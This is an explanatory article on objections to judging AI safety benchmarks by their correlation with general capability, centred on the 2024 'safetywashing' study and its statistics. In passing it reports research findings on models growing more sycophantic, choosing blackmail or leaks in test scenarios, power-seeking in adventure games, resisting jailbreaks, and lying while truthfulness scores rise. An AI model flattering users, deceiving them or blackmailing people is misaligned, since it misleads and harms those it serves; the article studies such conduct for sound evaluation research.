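# Objections to judging AI safety benchmarks by their correlation with general capability

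## How is a safety benchmark's correlation with capability measured, and what is concluded from it?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare AI models by a single number. Researchers have built many benchmarks for the safety of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Different benchmarks test whether a model repeats common falsehoods, helps with a cyberattack, or agrees with whatever the user believes. Developers quote the scores when they release a model, and researchers and funders use them to decide which problems still need work.

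Researchers from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and several universities examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general capability (Ren, Basart et al., 2024, *Safetywashing*). They scored dozens of language models on safety benchmarks and on tests of capabilities such as mathematics, reading and general knowledge. On around half of the safety benchmarks, models that did better on the capability tests also scored as safer. A developer could therefore train a larger model, see its safety scores rise and present the result as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing. They recommended that every new safety benchmark be published with its correlation with capability so that readers can spot this risk.

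Critics object that some safety properties should improve as models become more capable, and that the correlations depend on which models are sampled. They also point out that capability rises with model size and newer training methods, and that what remains of a safety score after subtracting capability may be mostly noise. These objections apply to different steps of the argument, so this section describes the steps first.

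### Rank correlation, principal components and reliability

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores move together. Spearman's rank correlation ignores the size of the scores and compares only the order in which they place the models. Take five invented models, A to E, in rising order of capability. On a safety test they finish, from worst to best, in the order A, C, B, D, E. Models B and C have swapped places, so each is one place out, and the other three sit in the same place in both lists. The formula is

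ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two places and n is the number of models. Here Σd² is 2 and n is 5, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1, while unrelated orders tend towards 0. Since only the order counts, it makes no difference whether the best model beats the worst by one point or by fifty.

No single test measures general capability, so researchers combine several into one score, the first principal component. This is the weighted sum of the tests that spreads the models out as far as possible (the squared weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always increase the spread). Suppose two reading tests correlate with each other at 0.9, and an arithmetic test correlates with each of them at 0.5. The weights are then 0.62 for each reading test and 0.48 for arithmetic, which is lower because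 arithmetic shares less with the other tests. A model that scores 1.0 and 1.2 standard deviations above average in reading and 0.5 above average in arithmetic gets 0.62 × 1.0 + 0.62 × 1.2 + 0.48 × 0.5, or about 1.6. In this example the component accounts for 76% of the variation in the three tests. The other 24% is variation that the combined score leaves out, such as when a model reads badly but calculates well.

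Reliability is the share of the variance in models' scores that comes from real differences between the models and not from measurement error. If the scores on a test have a variance of 25, and 10 of that comes from an unlucky choice of questions or an erratic grader, the reliability is 15/25, or 0.6. Low reliability pulls correlations towards zero, so a low correlation with capability can be a sign of a poor test. If a property's true correlation with capability is 0.9, this test would show a correlation of only about 0.70 (0.9 times the square root of 0.6), even if capability were measured perfectly.

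### From a table of scores to a capability correlation

Ren and colleagues build two tables of capability scores, each with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The first covers 26 chat models, which have been further trained to follow instructions and converse. The second covers 27 base models, which have had only the initial pretraining on text. All are open models of the time, including Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 and Google's Gemma. They have between half a billion and 180 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The twelve benchmarks include MMLU (academic knowledge across many subjects), MedQA (medical examination questions), GSM8K and MATH (school and competition mathematics), and tests of logic, common sense and text prediction.

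The next step is to standardise each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Without it, a test on which scores run from 10 to 90 would outweigh one on which they run from 70 to 85. The first principal component of the standardised table supplies a weight for each benchmark, and a model's capability score is the weighted sum of its row:

capability score of model *i* = w₁B<sub>i1</sub> + w₂B<sub>i2</sub> + … + w₁₂B<sub>i12</sub>,

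where B<sub>ij</sub> is the standardised result of model *i* on benchmark *j* and w<sub>j</sub> is that benchmark's weight. Among the chat models the scores run from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, a model from the French company Mistral. They have meaning only relative to the other models in the table. The component explains about 71% of the variance among chat models and 78% among base models. Put another way, one number carries as much of the chat models' variation as eight and a half of the twelve benchmarks would if they were unrelated to one another.

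In the NeurIPS version of their paper, which uses a somewhat different set of models and tests, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) say they derive the weights from rank correlations to limit the influence of outliers. The percentages of variance therefore refer to ranks.

The capability score can also be built in other ways, such as with a latent factor model. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that such a model gives each benchmark its own error term, whereas a principal component absorbs the benchmarks' measurement error along with what they share. The choice probably matters little for the order of the models, which is all that a rank correlation uses. The first author suspected that a plain average of the benchmarks would give very similar results, in a discussion under the group's own summary on the forum LessWrong (adamk, Ren and colleagues,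 2024, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*).

Ren and colleagues then score the same models on the safety benchmarks, reversing the metric where necessary so that a higher score always means a safer model. For attacks on a model's safeguards, for example, they count the share of attacks that fail. A safety benchmark's capability correlation is the Spearman correlation, across the models, between its scores and the capability scores.

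They also report a compute correlation, which uses training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model) instead of the capability score. Where no public figure exists, they estimate compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, the estimate is about 8.4 × 10²² operations. They obtained figures for 21 of the 26 chat models. The compute correlation does not depend on the choice of capability benchmarks, so it is a useful check on the correlation with the capability score. But it is far from independent evidence, because compute and the capability score correlate at 0.965 among base models, and a safety benchmark that correlates strongly with one will nearly always correlate strongly with the other.

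### The results for chat models

Ren and colleagues give two comparisons for judging whether a correlation of 0.6 or 0.8 is high. Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams meant to measure much the same thing, correlate at 0.815. The capability benchmarks in their table correlate with one another at 0.675 on average. They reason that a safety benchmark whose correlation with capability falls in that range is no more distinct from capability than one capability benchmark is from another.

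They treat any correlation below 0.40 as low. They give no derivation for this threshold, but it happens to be close to the minimum rank correlation that is statistically significant at the usual 5% level with 26 models.

The table gives seven of their results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What earns a higher score | Capability correlation | Compute correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Better answers in 80 multi-turn conversations, as graded by another language model | 0.79 | 0.80 |
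| ETHICS | Correct judgements about everyday moral situations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA MC1 | Choosing the true answer to questions that invite common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long passages of text | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| GCG jailbreaks | Resisting harmful requests that carry a computer-optimised string of characters | −0.28 | −0.09 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer that the user favours | −0.67 | −0.67 |
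| WMDP biosecurity | Wrong answers to questions about hazardous biology | −0.88 | −0.91 |

QuALITY tests reading comprehension, but it is relevant to safety because researchers have used it in experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check.

The benchmarks with high correlations all reward knowledge, comprehension or answer quality, and more capable models have more of each. WMDP's correlation is negative almost by construction, because its score falls as accuracy rises, and more capable models are more accurate on hard biology questions, as they are in any other subject. The other strongly negative result, on sycophancy, is more informative because it doesn't follow from the scoring method. The more capable chat models in this sample agreed with the user more.

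Ren and colleagues suggest a distinction between benchmarks of moral knowledge, such as ETHICS, and propensity benchmarks, which test what a model tends to do. They warn readers not to rely on this distinction without measuring the correlations. They also report that base models give similar results, which is true for most of the tests in the table. Resistance to GCG jailbreaks is an exception, with a correlation of −0.62 for base models.

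### The same measurement on newer models

The models in that sample are much less capable than those in use in late 2026, but the dominant common component is still present in newer data. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026, including benchmarks of professional and agentic work. Across 96 model configurations and twelve benchmarks, the first principal component explains 79.4% of the variance, and the average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.79. The comparison with 2024 is loose, because the benchmarks differ and one model can appear several times at different reasoning settings. Even so, a single capability score describes current models at least as well as it described those of 2024.

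Results for safety benchmarks remain mixed, and they depend on the metric as well as the benchmark. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, measuring capability with MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. One of their safety benchmarks, R-Judge, shows a model records of an AI agent's actions and has it decide which are unsafe. R-Judge's correlation with MMLU is 0.71 when the answers are scored by balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when the same answers are scored by specificity, the share of safe records that the model correctly labels safe.

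Scores on tests of what models tend to do still do not reliably rise with capability. Wang and colleagues also placed 21 models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Avoiding these actions correlated at −0.44 with the study's capability measure. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how prone models are to hazardous behaviour when acting as agents. It reports an ordinary (not rank) correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers.

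### Four conclusions from the numbers

Ren and colleagues draw four conclusions from correlations of this kind but do not always distinguish them. The distinctions matter because an argument that refutes one conclusion may not refute the others.

One conclusion is that a safety benchmark with a high capability correlation measures capability and not a distinct safety property, such as honesty. Those who draw this conclusion regard QuALITY as a capability benchmark and describe TruthfulQA as accuracy under a new name. They cite the jangle fallacy, a psychologists' term for the mistake of thinking that two things differ because they have different names. Drawing this conclusion from a correlation also requires the premise that two tests measure the same property if they rank models alike.

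The warning about safetywashing does not depend on that premise. It requires only that the safety score rises when a developer makes the model more capable, which can happen even if the benchmark measures something real about safety. Ren and colleagues give the example of BBQ, a test of social bias. In one part of the test, the text contains the answer to each question, so the task is mostly reading, and scores correlate with capability at 0.77. The BBQ paper presents that part as a comparison for the ambiguous questions, but Google DeepMind reported scores on it among the safety results for its Gemma models.

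The term "safetywashing" is older than the 2024 paper. Scholl (2022) proposed it on LessWrong, in *Safetywashing*, by analogy with greenwashing, which means making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. A reader replied that people in AI ethics were already using the term in 2018. *Beware safety-washing*, a later forum post, defines it as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that safety is a high priority for a company. These earlier uses cover publicity, company priorities and research agendas, without any particular focus on benchmarks.

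Ren and colleagues narrow the term "safetywashing" to research that does not improve safety more than it improves other properties, whether or not the safetywashing is intentional. The causes they list include public relations, the wording of grant applications, and the habit of treating whatever a safety team publishes as safety research. They propose that developers claim improved safety only where they can show differential safety progress, an improvement beyond what general capability gains would have brought.

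A rank correlation is an imperfect guide to the danger of safetywashing because it leaves out how much the score changes. If every model scores between 90 and 91, the order may follow capability perfectly, but there is little improvement to advertise. Ren and colleagues allow for this by saying that a benchmark needs both a high correlation and a steep slope to be useful for safetywashing. However, their main results give correlations, and they report slopes only occasionally. When a reader raised the point on LessWrong, adamk agreed that the variance of the scores across models would express it more naturally.

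A third conclusion concerns where safety researchers should spend their time. It draws on "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that methods that can use growing amounts of compute eventually overtake those that researchers refine at a fixed amount. The argument is that if a safety problem shrinks as models grow, scaling will deal with it, so safety researchers should work on problems that persist or get worse with scale. adamk and colleagues write that properties that improve with scale "can be left to capabilities researchers". Ren and colleagues make the point most plainly in the conference version, where they even count a high correlation on a meaningful safety metric as a good outcome.

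The forecast that scaling will solve a safety problem assumes that the trend will continue in models outside the sample and that the benchmark captures the safety property in question. The second assumption contradicts the conclusion that the benchmark merely measures capability, so the same correlation cannot support both the forecast and that conclusion. For example, if QuALITY measures only reading comprehension, the rise in its scores with scale is not evidence that scaling will solve the problem of supervising superhuman systems. Ren and colleagues restrict the forecast to benchmarks that meaningfully capture a desired safety property, but a correlation cannot show which benchmarks do.

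In the most ambitious of the four conclusions, Ren and colleagues propose defining AI safety, as a field of machine learning research, as a set of goals "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". Their reason is that verbal arguments have been a poor guide to the correlations, and their main example is adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand deliberately misleading inputs. On ANLI, an older test built from sentences that had fooled earlier models, the capability correlation is 0.815. On human-written jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards, it is −0.31. Much the same argument for treating robustness as separate from capability applies to both tests, but it is right only for the jailbreaks. They also call alignment theory, by which they mean abstract argument used to set priorities for experimental work, counterproductive as a guide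 to machine learning research.

The example is a good reason to measure before arguing. But the definition is a proposal about what the field should count as its own work, so the example doesn't settle it. Someone could accept every figure in the table and still hold that a property every AI system needs in order to be safe belongs to safety research, whether or not it improves with scale.

### Benchmarks that fall outside the argument

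adamk and colleagues limit their analysis to what they call "hill-climbing" benchmarks, those whose scores researchers try to raise. They exempt "diagnostic" benchmarks, which show whether a model has reached a certain threshold of capability. The distinction follows from the concern with incentives. A correlation with capability does harm when people compete on the score and can win by building a more capable model; if the purpose is only to find out what a model can do, there is no competition to distort.

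Whether a benchmark is exempt depends more on how it is used than on what it contains. A government office that runs WMDP to learn whether a new model can answer questions about dangerous pathogens is using it as a diagnostic, and the correlation of −0.88 is the information it wanted. A developer who runs the same questions to check how well a technique removes hazardous knowledge is trying to raise the score, so the correlation matters. Because it is negative, a more capable model will tend to score worse, and nobody can pass off extra capability as a safety improvement.

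## Does a high correlation show that a safety benchmark measures only capability?

The claim that a highly correlated safety benchmark measures only capability draws on the idea of the jangle fallacy, the mistake of assuming that two things differ because their names do. If students finish in nearly the same order on a "numeracy" test and a "quantitative reasoning" test, a school that buys both learns little from the second. Ren and colleagues apply this reasoning to ETHICS, TruthfulQA and QuALITY, arguing that the word "ethics" or "truthful" in a benchmark's title is no evidence that it measures anything new.

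ETHICS has a correlation of 0.82 with general capability, which is high enough for this reasoning to apply by both of their standards. It matches the correlation between SAT and ACT mathematics scores and is well above 0.675, the average correlation between capability benchmarks.

The comparison with 0.675 is slightly unfair because that figure describes pairs of single benchmarks, whereas a capability correlation compares one benchmark with a score that combines twelve. Combining tests cancels some of their individual errors, so most benchmarks will correlate more strongly with the combined score than with another single test. A better comparison is how strongly each of the twelve capability benchmarks correlates with the combined score. For chat models, these correlations range from 0.615 for MATH to 0.897 for MedQA, with an average of 0.83. On this evidence, ETHICS (0.822) and TruthfulQA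 (0.812) behave like typical capability benchmarks. They fall just below the average even though the capability score includes the results of the twelve benchmarks but not theirs.

However, typical capability benchmarks differ from one another in important ways. MedQA, a medical test, correlates with the capability score at 0.90, and PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, correlates at 0.89. A hospital choosing a model to answer medical questions would still need the MedQA result, because a PIQA score does not show whether the model can answer them.

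### Different properties that rise together

Two different properties can produce nearly the same ranking if one causes the other or if they have a common cause. Among primary school children, for example, height and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age, but measuring a child's height does not test their vocabulary.

Model size also explains some of the correlation between language models' scores on different tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports an average rank correlation of 0.64 between 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning problems. Subtracting the scores predicted by each model's parameter count lowers the average to 0.48, so much of the correlation remains.

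General capability may contribute to a model's ETHICS score without being all that the benchmark measures. A model has to understand a situation before it can judge the conduct in it, so better reading should raise the score. But a model could understand a story perfectly and still approve of cruelty. If the models in a sample differ greatly in understanding but very little in how well they judge what they understand, their ETHICS scores will follow capability closely. A developer could later train a model that understands just as well but judges badly, and its ETHICS score would be lower while its MMLU score stayed high. A high correlation therefore shows that scores tracked capability in the models tested, but not that they must do so in every model.

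A high correlation may also reflect a flaw in the benchmark. In a footnote to their summary, adamk and colleagues acknowledge that a highly correlated benchmark "might simply fail to robustly capture the property". Ren and colleagues make a similar argument about alignment with human preferences. If the dangerous edge cases persist in more capable models, they argue, then current alignment benchmarks are missing them. This claim is easier to defend than the charge of a jangle fallacy, because it criticises the test and leaves open whether the property is distinct from capability.

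### What discriminant validity requires

Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of personality and intelligence. They expect a test to correlate with other tests of the same property (convergent validity) and to correlate less with tests of different properties (discriminant validity). In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking both with a table of correlations among several properties, each measured by several methods.

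A benchmark's correlation with capability is only one of several correlations that help show what it measures. Suppose researchers test honesty and knowledge, each once with multiple-choice questions and once in conversation, and the two multiple-choice tests correlate at 0.80. If the two honesty tests correlate with each other at 0.90, there is good reason to treat honesty as a separate property despite the 0.80. If they correlate at only 0.50, the multiple-choice honesty test has more in common with the multiple-choice knowledge test than with the other honesty test, and its name is misleading. Researchers can also check whether the shared format explains the 0.80 by seeing if the multiple-choice honesty test correlates much less with knowledge shown in conversation.

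Papers that introduce benchmarks often give no evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) gave any such evidence, and 35.2% compared their benchmark with others that measure similar phenomena.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, carried out an adapted version of the 1959 check on 48 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept that their creators set out to measure. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others in their own group. (For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlations with capability were negative.)

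They also looked at answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the models' answers and predicted them first from a single ability score per model, shared by both benchmarks, and then from a separate ability score for each benchmark. If separate scores predict better, the benchmarks probably draw on different abilities. They measured the predictions by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. When an ethics benchmark was paired with a capability benchmark, separate scores raised AUC by only 0.012 on average, the same as for pairs of capability benchmarks.

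This supports Ren and colleagues on ETHICS, but tests of knowledge and reasoning fail the same check. Separate scores improved prediction by 0.011 for a knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark, less than the 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. If such figures show that moral judgement is only capability, they also show that knowledge and reasoning are a single ability, at least as these benchmarks measure them.

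Some safety concepts did need separate scores. Scoring the refusal of harmful requests separately from the wrongful refusal of harmless ones improved prediction by 0.062, compared with 0.021 for two refusal benchmarks and 0.010 for two over-refusal benchmarks. In three other pairs, a fairly high correlation hid differences in the answers. CALM, a test of bias, correlates at 0.57 with a test of matching database records, yet separate scores improved prediction by 0.063. The other two pairs correlate at 0.50 and 0.51, and separate scores improved prediction by 0.030 and 0.035. These cases show that the way a test ranks models can be a misleading guide to what it measures, but none of the three correlations is near the 0.8 of ETHICS.

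BBQ accuracy may follow capability because poor reasoning can produce the same wrong answers as bias. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct choice is that the question is unanswerable. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly, and an accuracy score counts both answers as equally wrong. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. Together, the test's content and these correlations are much better evidence that BBQ accuracy reflects capability than a correlation alone would be.

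How a benchmark is scored can affect its correlations more than the concept it tests. Desai and colleagues found that, among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted a higher correlation between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. The main divide was between benchmarks graded by a language model and those that are not.

The correlation for TruthfulQA also depends on which version of the test is used. The 0.81 that Ren and colleagues report is for the multiple-choice version, which most resembles their capability benchmarks. When chat models write their own answers and GPT-4o grades them for truth, the correlation is 0.33. It rises to 0.73 when answers must be informative as well as true. The difference arises partly because a model can avoid falsehood by saying "I have no comment", which earns credit for truth but not for information.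 Declining to answer is unhelpful, but the tendency to do so could matter for honesty, and in these models it did not simply follow capability. The description of TruthfulQA as just another measure of accuracy therefore fits the multiple-choice version much better than the benchmark as a whole.

### The Brier score contains accuracy

Ren and colleagues' argument is strongest for the Brier score, a common measure of calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right on 70% of the questions it answers with 70% confidence. For each question, let *c* be the model's confidence in its chosen answer, and let *z* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the average of (*c* − *z*)² over all questions, and lower is better.

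Now take all the questions that the model answers with confidence *c*, and call the share it gets right *a*. A right answer costs (1 − *c*)² and a wrong one costs *c*², so the average is

*a*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *a*)*c*² = (*a* − *c*)² + *a*(1 − *a*).

The first term on the right is calibration error, the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The second is called refinement, and it does not depend on how well confidence matches accuracy. It is largest when the model is right half the time and shrinks to zero as accuracy approaches 100%. (The full formula that Ren and colleagues print averages over every answer option, but their split, like this one, applies to confidence in the chosen answer.)

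Refinement can decide the ranking, as an invented example shows. Model A gets 90% of its answers right but always reports 80% confidence. Its Brier score is 0.01 (calibration) + 0.09 (refinement) = 0.10. Model B gets 60% right and always reports 60%, so its calibration is perfect, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Model A scores better on a measure of calibration although it is worse calibrated. The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which is the square root of the average calibration term, is 0.10 for A and 0 for B, so it ranks them correctly.

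The published correlations fit this explanation. They are between each calibration score and accuracy on the same questions, rather than the capability score. Both calibration metrics are reversed so that a higher score means better calibration.

| Metric | MMLU, chat models | MMLU, after temperature tuning | PIQA, chat models | ImageNet, vision models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.955 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.985 |
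| RMS calibration error | 0.20 | −0.08 | 0.48 | 0.15 |

Temperature tuning adjusts a model's confidences with a single setting so that they match its accuracy better. With less calibration error, the Brier score consists almost entirely of refinement, and its correlation with accuracy rises from 0.955 to 0.999. The RMS results vary more between datasets, and the 0.48 on PIQA is above the 0.40 cut-off for "low", but the contrast between the two metrics is large in every column.

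Ren and colleagues note that the Brier score can still be useful for comparing calibration techniques on a single model, where accuracy hardly changes and the score may therefore isolate calibration. It is misleading for comparing models that differ in accuracy. Ren and colleagues recommend RMS calibration error as an example for other safety benchmarks to follow, because it excludes the capability component by design.

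Nobody has shown a similar overlap for ETHICS or TruthfulQA. The Brier correlation compares two statistics computed from the same answers, and one of them mathematically includes accuracy. The ETHICS correlation compares answers about moral situations with answers about medicine, mathematics and other subjects, and no formula requires the two to agree. To make an equally strong case, researchers would have to show how much of the ETHICS score comes from general reading and reasoning. As a first step, they could test such secondary skills separately, as Bean and colleagues suggest. For ETHICS, they could ask models factual questions about each situation before asking for a moral judgement. If models that understood the situations equally well also judged them equally well, the claim that ETHICS measures only capability would be much more convincing.

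### Noise can make a correlation look low

The opposite mistake is to take a low correlation as proof that a benchmark measures something distinct. Measurement error can produce one, and when neither score is perfectly reliable, the formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of capability score × reliability of benchmark).

Suppose that a safety property has a true correlation of 0.8 with capability. The capability score combines many tests and has a reliability of 0.95, but the safety benchmark has a reliability of only 0.25. The observed correlation will be about 0.8 × √(0.95 × 0.25), or 0.39. Under the 0.40 cut-off it counts as low, and a reader might take the benchmark for a good measure of something other than capability. (The formula is exact for ordinary correlations and approximate for rank correlations.)

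Even a well-made test can have a reliability near 0.25. If a test has 200 questions and a typical model has an even chance of answering each one correctly, luck alone gives a model's score a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. If the real differences between models have a standard deviation of 2 points, only about a quarter of the variance in scores reflects those differences. With 1,800 questions of the same kind, the test would measure the same property, but its reliability would rise to about 0.74 and the observed correlation to 0.67, almost exactly the average correlation between capability benchmarks.

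Noise could explain the pattern in the ETHICS results. For chat models, the five parts of the benchmark have correlations with general capability between 0.39 and 0.75, all lower than the 0.82 for the whole. The part on deontology (duties and obligations), at 0.39, would count as low on its own. Combining the parts may have cancelled some of their measurement error, although each part could also measure something distinct that disappears in the total. Published reliabilities would help to distinguish these explanations, but few are available. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

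Noise is not always severe enough to matter. In Wang and colleagues' blackmail and leaking scenarios, scores on the two halves of the test correlated at 0.70. Even if the whole test were no more reliable than that, noise would shrink a correlation by only about a sixth. A developer therefore could not dismiss every low correlation as measurement error, though no one should accept a low correlation without a reliability figure.

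A metric can also have a low correlation because it rewards the wrong thing. R-Judge's specificity barely correlates with MMLU, but a model that labelled every record safe would get a perfect specificity score without telling safe records from dangerous ones. Wang and colleagues calculate that a model answering "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 on F1, the benchmark's official metric. That is higher than five of the 21 models they tested, all of which make some distinction between safe and unsafe records. F1 correlates with MMLU at 0.76, so both metrics are open to a trivial strategy despite their very different correlations with capability.

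Ren and colleagues caution in their introduction, and again for their bias results, that a low correlation does not necessarily indicate anything about a benchmark's quality. They are less careful in their methods section, where they treat a low correlation as an indication that the benchmark measures attributes distinct from capability. The caution is right, because a benchmark that measures nothing would also be expected to have a low correlation.

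### How far the scores move

A correlation also leaves out how far the scores move, which matters more for safetywashing than for the question of what a benchmark measures. The reader who raised this under adamk and colleagues' summary, nostalgebraist, pointed out how closely the slope of a regression line is tied to the correlation:

slope = correlation × (standard deviation of benchmark scores / standard deviation of capability scores).

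The capability scores are the same for every benchmark, so once the correlation is known, the only new information in the slope is how widely the benchmark's scores vary between models. Nostalgebraist suggested reporting that variance directly, or reporting only the slope, since a developer can use a metric for safetywashing if it rises a lot with capability.

Suppose two benchmarks each have an ordinary correlation of 0.9 with capability, but the standard deviation of models' scores is half a point on one and 15 points on the other. The chat models' capability scores have a standard deviation of about 3, which is also roughly the increase from Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 70B. The expected gain from that increase is roughly half a point on the first benchmark and 14 points on the second. Only the second gain is large enough for a developer to have much to advertise, but a table of correlations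 would list 0.9 for both benchmarks.

Adam Khoja, who posts as adamk, replied that the group had focused on correlations to have one standard metric for all benchmarks, and had not thought closely about which metric was preferable. He reasoned that if scores barely differ between models of very different capability, a safety technique may improve them much more than extra capability does, and capability gains will not hide the improvement. Khoja thought this was usually true but not always, and added that low variance can have causes unrelated to a benchmark's quality. MoralChoice, a test of moral decisions in the group's own data, has little variance because most models score close to 100%, which also leaves almost no room for a safety technique to improve the score.

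## If a safety property should improve with capability, is the improvement real safety progress?

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft prescriptions, and the model sometimes writes milligrams where it should write micrograms. A more capable model makes this mistake less often, so patients are safer. A good test of prescription errors would rank the more capable model higher, and across many models its capability correlation would be high. By Ren and colleagues' reasoning, the test would then be open to safetywashing, and safety researchers would do better to work on something else. The central objection to that reasoning is that the improvement is genuine. It runs as follows:

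1. Some of the harm that AI systems cause comes from misunderstanding, ignorance or poor reasoning.
2. More capable models misunderstand less, know more and reason better, so they cause less harm of this kind.
3. A valid test of such harm must therefore give more capable models higher scores.
4. So a high capability correlation does not show that a gain on the test is fake.

Ren and colleagues accept the premise, writing in their introduction that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. The conclusion is also modest, since it leaves open whether any particular gain is genuine. Scores on a test can rise with capability even if the test doesn't measure harm.

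Even so, the argument raises a problem for two of the group's proposals. The group advises benchmark designers to look for safety properties that do not correlate with capability. For prescription errors, a low correlation would be a bad sign, because it would suggest that the test was too noisy to detect that more capable models make fewer of them. The group also proposes to define AI safety research by goals that are separable from capability, which would exclude prescription errors from the field even if they harmed many patients.

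The objection is stronger for safety properties where a lack of capability causes the harm than for those where it is only a small part of the problem.

### Misread instructions

An assistant told to "clear out the old backups" may delete the only copy of an important file. A model that better understands how offices work would keep the latest copy or ask first. In this case, greater capability removes the cause of the harm, so the objection is right that the improvement is real safety progress.

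An older worry is about badly stated goals. Ren and colleagues quote a classic version, in which a system optimises a function of many variables but its stated goal depends on only some of them. The system will often push the others to extreme values. If a self-driving car's goal is the shortest journey time, with no mention of comfort or speed limits, the best solution by that measure is to drive as fast as possible. A more capable system might infer that nobody meant this. But if it pursues the stated goal anyway, its capability helps it find more extreme solutions. Scores on a test of misunderstanding and a test of exploiting badly stated goals could therefore correlate with capability in opposite directions, although people call both "alignment".

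The alignment benchmarks in the 2024 study isolate neither problem. On MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena (now LMArena, with a capability correlation of 0.62), a well-informed answer beats a dull one even when both models understood the request equally well. The objection would be a good defence of a test built to detect misread instructions, but it gives these two benchmarks much less support.

### Moral knowledge and moral conduct

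More capable models score higher on ETHICS, and some of that improvement is useful. A model has no reason to keep a message private if it does not realise that forwarding it could get someone hurt. But knowledge improves conduct only in a model that acts on it. Ren and colleagues collect arguments for studying machine ethics, one of which distinguishes cognitive empathy, which means understanding what another person feels, from compassionate empathy, which includes wanting to help. Sociopaths can have cognitive empathy with little compassionate empathy. Ren and colleagues also list the opposing argument that smarter AI systems will be more moral, because intelligence and cooperation are correlated in humans. They regard both arguments as unreliable and prefer to look at measurements.

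The measurements of conduct do not show a steady improvement with capability. Sycophancy got worse, and the results for the study's other conduct benchmark, MACHIAVELLI, are unclear. MACHIAVELLI places models in text-based adventure games and counts their harmful and power-seeking choices. The longer version of the paper gives correlations of −0.46 for power-seeking and −0.53 for ethical violations. In the conference version, Ren and colleagues give 0.46 and 0.55 and write that these tendencies decrease as capability improves. The sizes are so close that the two versions probably differ in which direction they count as safe. Until someone establishes which version is right, MACHIAVELLI is not good evidence for either side.

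In newer data, Wang and colleagues extended their blackmail and leaking scenarios from 21 models to 40, and the correlation between capability and good conduct shrank from −0.44 to −0.16. Among the 19 added models alone, it was 0.07. In the original sample, the same capability measure correlated at 0.60 with success on retail customer-service tasks, so it predicted competence at a job but not better behaviour.

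A model's developer appears to matter more than its capability. After adjusting the safety rankings for capability, Wang and colleagues found that differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in the blackmail and leaking scenarios, and more than half in a test of jailbreaks. The comparison included only a few models from each developer and cannot show what caused the differences. Still, the results don't support the premise that capability reduces this kind of harm.

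### Truthfulness and honesty

A statement is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. Someone who sincerely gives the wrong date for a battle is honest but not truthful. More knowledge will correct that error, but it won't stop a speaker who knows the date from lying about it.

A truthfulness score can rise while honesty gets worse. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions. The weaker one gives 30 false answers through ignorance and tells 2 lies, so 68 of its answers are true. The stronger one gives 10 false answers through ignorance and tells 6 lies, so 84 are true. Users of the stronger model benefit from getting half as many false answers, but it lies three times as often. A developer who reported the rise from 68 to 84 as progress on honesty would be safetywashing, even though the score was measured correctly.

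This confusion is a real risk with TruthfulQA. Ren and colleagues note that researchers commonly use it to study deception as well as truthfulness. MASK, a newer benchmark, is designed to measure honesty directly. The objection therefore defends TruthfulQA as a test of whether models repeat misconceptions, but not as a test of whether they deceive.

### Who gets the credit, and is the world safer?

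Ren and colleagues can grant that a gain is genuine and still deny that it is progress in safety research. If a developer trains a larger model for commercial reasons and it makes fewer prescription errors, that improvement would have happened without a safety team. Differential safety progress is the improvement beyond what ordinary scaling would have produced. Suppose ordinary scaling would have taken a model from 60 to 70 on a safety test, and the released model scores 76. The model is 16 points safer in this respect, but only 6 of those points are differential progress.

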